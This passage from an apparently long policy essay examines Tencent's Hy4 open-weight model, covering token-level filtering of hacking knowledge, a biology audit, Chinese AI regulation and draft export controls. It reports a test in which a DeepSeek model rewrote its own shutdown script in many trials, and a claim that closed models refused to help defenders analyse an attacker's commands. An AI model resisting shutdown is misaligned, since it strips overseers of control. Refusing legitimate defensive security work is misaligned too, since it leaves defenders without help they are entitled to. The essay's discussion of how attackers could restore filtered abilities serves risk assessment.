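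In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford (2026) tested whether filtering training data still works as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering was more effective on larger models. On medical text, their largest filtered models did no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Their models were far smaller than Hy4, but the trend is encouraging for Tencent's approach.

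These results may not carry over to hacking. Knowledge of pathogens consists largely of specialised facts, which a model cannot easily work out if it was not trained on them. Attacking software also takes facts, but it relies more on programming and persistent debugging, which Tencent deliberately trained Hy4 to do. Someone who wants to restore the missing hacking knowledge can start with a model that already programs very well. They can train it on the exploits and detailed solutions to hacking exercises that security researchers have published for decades.

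An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Hy4's million-token input has room for several textbooks on penetration testing, and the model can also search the web. The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found with information supplied in the prompt therefore matters more for Hy4 than it did for their small models. Tencent's filter probably makes Hy4 less capable of hacking as released and makes that capability harder to add. Tencent could measure how much harder by training a copy of Hy4 on the material it removed and seeing how quickly the model regains the skill.

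### The biology audit

For biology, Tencent instead had its own experts judge Hy4's abilities from records of its work on biological tasks, according to 智东西. They found that it had a strong grasp of basic biology but a limited ability to turn that knowledge into a workable experimental plan. It was clearly behind the leading models in open-ended experiment design. The experts did not find that it made biological or chemical attacks significantly easier.

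The distinction between knowing and doing is sensible. A student can explain how a virus enters a cell without being able to grow one, and much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in details that textbooks leave out. Hy4 is stronger in computational biology. With Hyra 2.0, it developed HyCell, a model for analysing single cells that roughly matched the best existing one with about a fourteenth of the parameters. That doesn't contradict the audit, but "limited" doesn't apply to all of biology.

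The audit also covers only the model as Tencent built it, and people who download Hy4 can change it. OpenAI addressed this problem before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then tested the result. It still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model already on the market. This kind of test is a better guide to the risks of open weights than an audit of the original model, because it accounts for changes an attacker would make. And if Hy4 is weak at planning experiments simply because it lacks the ability, Tencent's next and much larger model may be better at it without anyone intending that.

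### The system card and outside tests

The system card that Tencent published with Hy4's weights describes the model's safety tests, their results and the known risks, 凤凰网 reports. Tencent presented the card as continuing its practice of disclosing safety evaluations with its models, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Hunyuan-Large and HunyuanVideo papers. Still, developers who build on Hy4 now have a safety document to start from, which users of the earlier models lacked.

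Tencent chose the tests, ran them and reported the results, so outside checks matter. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, covers Hunyuan models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched in November 2025. The platform runs benchmarks on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It scores each model for capability and safe behaviour, then combines the scores into a risk index. A combined index is reasonable for a model on a company's server, but it will tend to understate the risk of open-weight models like Hy4, because anyone can remove the refusals that earn them a good safety score. For open weights, the capability score deserves more attention.

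Open weights make independent testing easier. A university group can examine Hy4 without permission and retrain it as an attacker would, which closed developers rarely allow. But while outsiders could send prompts to Hy4 from its launch, they could not test how it withstood retraining until the weights were already public.

### The price of leaving things out

Removing knowledge of attacks can hurt defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it with tens of thousands of automated actions. Hugging Face's security team first tried a model from a leading American company but found it unusable, Fortune (2026) reported. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to detect the attack and understand its extent. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has said that closed American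 models such as Claude refused to analyse the attacker's commands, according to Techkoll.

People usually cite this story in favour of open models, but it is also a warning about Hy4. A model needs training on attackers' methods to interpret their commands, and Tencent filtered reverse engineering, which malware analysts use every day, out of Hy4's training data. A hosted provider can lift its filters only for a hospital's security team, but Tencent cannot do that with a single set of public weights. Both the hospital and its attackers could retrain Hy4 on the missing material.

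Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, limited the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a month before Hy4. Techkoll reports that the South China Morning Post asked in November whether Chinese companies could curb such risks without losing their edge, and that it linked the new caution to a series of hacking incidents involving both American and Chinese firms.

So far there is little sign that the filter has hurt Hy4 commercially. The model led the Chinese models on Agent Arena. Tencent's own list of areas where it trails the best closed models includes advanced mathematics, long programming projects and questions about images, and security work is not among the weaknesses that 智东西 names from that list. Most customers want a model to build a website or read a financial report and will never notice what is missing, and the security firms that do notice can choose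 another model.

Attackers can still use GLM 5.2 and Tencent's own preview from August, so filtering Hy4 reduces only what Hy4 adds to the tools already in circulation. The benefit will grow only if the next generation of open-weight models is clearly better at hacking than these and most of the companies that release them filter too.

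## Chinese rules and the argument over open models

If China required every developer to filter dangerous material out of training data, the value of Tencent's filter would not depend on what its competitors chose to do. China regulates AI more closely than most countries, but its most detailed rules cover chatbots and other services for the Chinese public, and largely do not apply to companies that only publish weights. By contrast, the export controls that the government proposed in October 2026 would cover some transfers of weights but not hosted services.

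### One model, two routes

The main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures of July 2023, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies. Article 2 limits them to services for "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China", in the English text of Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). An earlier draft named those who develop generative AI as well as those who use it, and also covered companies that served the public indirectly. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the final version dropped the references to developers and indirect services, and added an exception for organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. These changes took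 most open-weight releases out of the rules.

If Tencent offers Hy4 to the Chinese public through its chatbot Yuanbao, it must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator, because a chatbot can influence public opinion. It must use lawfully obtained training data and keep out forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If illegal content gets through, Tencent has to remove it, retrain the model to prevent a repeat and report the incident.

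Tencent generates nothing for users when it uploads the same weights to Hugging Face. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reported that a paper in *Science*, by a team led by Tongji University Law School, described this as an open-source exemption. The exemption covers models released on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A researcher in Shanghai can download Hy4 and experiment with it without registering. If she opens a chatbot built on it to the Chinese public, she becomes the provider and takes on the duties that Tencent has for Yuanbao. A company in Brazil that offers such a chatbot to Brazilians has no duties under the Measures.

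This leaves a gap, because the Measures require no test of the weights when they are published. The gap matters less inside China. Webster points out that getting online there involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. The authorities could probably trace someone who used one to reach a large audience, but they lack that power over users abroad.

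The rules for services still influence the models people download. Tencent trains Hy4 knowing that it must also meet the rules for chatbots in China, and Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A foreign user may therefore get a model that avoids certain questions about Chinese politics but lacks the filters Tencent runs on its own servers. If Tencent publishes a model without ever offering it as a service in China, the rules lose even this indirect influence.

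### Rules since 2025

The newer rules mostly follow the same pattern. Since September 2025, services in China have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Tencent can add these labels to every picture its image service produces, but someone who runs HunyuanImage at home can leave them off. Chinese platforms must still check uploads for signs of AI generation.

China introduced new rules or guidance on ethics, AI agents and humanlike AI in July 2026, according to Zhao's *China's new AI rules*. The rules on humanlike AI apply to services that imitate a person for sustained emotional interaction. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba switched off customised characters in their chatbots before the rules took effect, and that Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. Users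 protested that they had lost their conversations. A user who had built the same companion on downloaded Hunyuan weights would have kept the character and the chat history.

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is broader but vaguer. Its new Article 20 directs the state to support AI while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* adds that the national legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, though the government has published no draft of a general AI law.

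Legal scholars have drafted AI laws of their own. One of these, the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would reduce open-source developers' liability under certain conditions. People who give away components of an AI system would not be liable if they clearly explained the components' functions and safety risks. Those who give away a complete system would have to show that their compliance arrangements met national standards. Tencent's paper on Hunyuan-Large would have been little help in showing this, because it has no safety results, but the system card for Hy4 would help.

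Another draft by scholars, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts duties on developers as well as providers. Developers would have to explain a system's purpose and main workings and take the measures needed to keep it safe. This would bring back the word that the regulators removed in 2023. A company could then owe duties for weights even if it had only published them.

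Liao and Zhang, two scholars at Tongji University, want incentives for open source to come first. They would add an early-warning system for its risks and prepare tiered rules in case policy later shifts towards control. That approach suits a government that wants the benefits now. But an early warning is less useful for published weights than for a service, because regulators cannot recall the weights.

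### Support with conditions

Official policy favours open source. In July 2025 China's Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open-source communities with safety guidelines, and for the free flow of non-sensitive technical resources. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy, issued in August, promotes an open-source ecosystem as part of a plan that runs to 2035, according to HSF Kramer. It also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits.

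The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from a national standards committee, is more cautious. Its first version, in September 2024, warned that a flaw in a base model can pass to everything built on it. Version 2.0, a year later, also warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) says Version 2.0 reworked the classification of risks and proposed graded controls across a system's whole life.

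In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness" and to keep AI secure and controllable. Some observers took the first remark as a promise that the releases would continue, but Webster rightly disagrees. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan that predates large language models, and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security without saying which takes priority when the two conflict.

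Officials were already discussing restrictions privately. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led the talks, which began in June and covered options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Yet Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) says that the leaders of Chinese laboratories at the Shanghai conference reported no government pressure to close their models. It warned that the consensus might be less durable than they believed. The ministry published its proposals three months later.

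### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. The commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November. It also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from that day until a final list takes effect. Registration covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as well as selling it.

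A large model would fall under the restrictions if it met any of three criteria, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*: training with at least 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all meet the parameter criterion. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft also bans exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and restricts exports of those trained on "important data", regardless of size.

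Hy4 is probably below the two numerical limits. It has 770 billion parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb it would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. It is closer to meeting the ranking test, since it came 13th on Agent Arena and a different leaderboard could put it in the top ten. Its planned successor, which Tencent says will be much larger, is more likely to qualify.

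Tencent could still publish a model that passed a threshold. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that the controls would not cover technology already made public as open source. Companies that want to open-source a restricted technology could get an automatic licence almost as soon as they filed. For a model that meets one of the thresholds, the table shows how this fits with the 2023 Measures.

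| What the company does | 2023 Interim Measures | Draft export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a chatbot for the public in China | Apply | Do not apply |
| Offers the model to foreign users through an app or programming interface | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Do not apply | Licence needed |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Do not apply | Automatic licence possible |
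| Publishes the weights for the first time | Do not apply | Automatic licence possible |
| Shares weights that are already public | Do not apply | Do not apply |

An automatic licence would close part of the gap in the 2023 rules, because the government would learn about a powerful model before its weights were public. But it may not learn much about the model's safety. The main details required for the interim registration are the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These details suit a sale to one foreign customer better than a free worldwide release, and they do not include test results for cyberattacks or biology.

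An account linked to the state broadcaster announced on 23 October that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. MiniMax's registration covers both open-source release and licensing abroad for some recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The approval of unreleased models suggests that the ministry is more interested in tracking releases than in blocking them.

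The draft is stricter about hacking. It would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that helps find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing by showing how much AI could strengthen cyberattacks. Tencent left attack techniques out of Hy4's training, which is consistent with this concern. However, Tencent's security agent looks for software flaws, so it may come closer to the restricted list than Hy4 does.

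### Scrutiny, access and standing

The debate over openness predates the export controls. In February 2025 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in Paris that open-source AI was safer because everyone could see how it worked and help to improve it. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could use it too, but conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's open model than in ChatGPT. Like Fu, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), linked safety to openness, saying in July 2026 that security comes from openness and not from barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*).

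Outside scrutiny does find flaws in open models, but releasing a fix is less effective than it is for ordinary open-source software. Most software users want a patch because the flaw endangers them, whereas a person who downloaded a model to attack others has no reason to install a safer version.

A second argument for open models is that they widen access. Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has said that open source was central to DeepSeek's popularity because developers could adapt its models without paying the full cost of training, according to chinapolicy. Open models also limit the power of the few companies that can afford to train the best ones. A hospital with Hy4's weights can keep using them if Tencent raises its prices or closes its service. The hospital still needs expensive computers and relies on Tencent or a competitor for the next model, but it is less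 dependent than if it rented access to a model the provider could change or withdraw.

Open models also help China's standing. Webster argues that free models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may win China goodwill and cloud customers, and challenge American companies' high prices. The government has supported open weights because it wants these benefits, but its motives could change. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that state support had been substantial and warned that it might not last. A serious attack traced to a Chinese model would damage the reputation built by the free releases.

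### The case for caution

In November 2026 Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation that also monitors Hunyuan models, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports. Those guardrails run on the provider's side, so people who download the weights don't get them. This was an artificial test of one model, but it shows why approval of a hosted service is weak evidence that the same model is safe as a download.

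DeepSeek published a risk policy about a week later. In it, DeepSeek defends open weights because they help research and let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, but the policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights. Before a release, DeepSeek will compare the model with the strongest one that can be downloaded at the time and with leading closed models. This comparison is sensible because publishing a model that is no more dangerous than what people can already get adds little risk.

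This test is weak because companies raise the baseline for one another. If DeepSeek publishes a model slightly more capable of hacking than GLM, the next company can compare its own model with DeepSeek's and go slightly further. These small increases may add up to a harmful one even if each release looks harmless. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, and the policy refers to the "red lines" in a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Which standard DeepSeek follows when the two conflict will matter a good deal.

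Opponents of restriction can reply that the dangers have been limited so far. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests are more likely than fear of political dissent to push Beijing towards control, but in the summer of 2026 an assessment by the American and British governments found Kimi K3 significantly behind in offensive hacking. However, The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites estimates that a Chinese laboratory could be as little as four months from matching Anthropic's Mythos, and predicts a mixture of open and closed models as a result.

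### Where Tencent stands

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, also favours a mixture. In November 2026 he warned that AI would soon reach a critical threshold in biology, which could speed up drug discovery but also bring bioweapons and new pandemics, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026). He still argued against simply closing models. He wants a middle way because it could let more people use AI for defence, according to Techkoll's summary of reports in the South China Morning Post and The Decoder. He also urged the industry to proceed carefully, since Chinese models are not far behind American ones.

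Yao's argument works better for hacking than for biology. In cybersecurity, Tencent could at least try to separate repairing flaws from exploiting them, and Hugging Face's use of GLM after Hugging Face was attacked shows what defenders gain from an open model. But Yao says that attack and defence are harder to separate in biology. Knowing which changes make a virus spread more easily helps both people designing a vaccine and anyone trying to make the virus more dangerous. Tencent therefore cannot expect to repeat its approach to hacking by removing only the dangerous knowledge.

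If Yao is right about the threshold, Tencent will face a harder choice with a later model. It could leave advanced biology out of training, but would then lose much of the drug discovery he hopes for. Or it could keep the weights of its best biology models on its own servers and give vetted researchers access, while continuing to publish other models. The second option would be a reasonable use of the mixture he recommends. Tencent says Hy4 remains well below high-risk levels in biology, so it has not yet had to choose.
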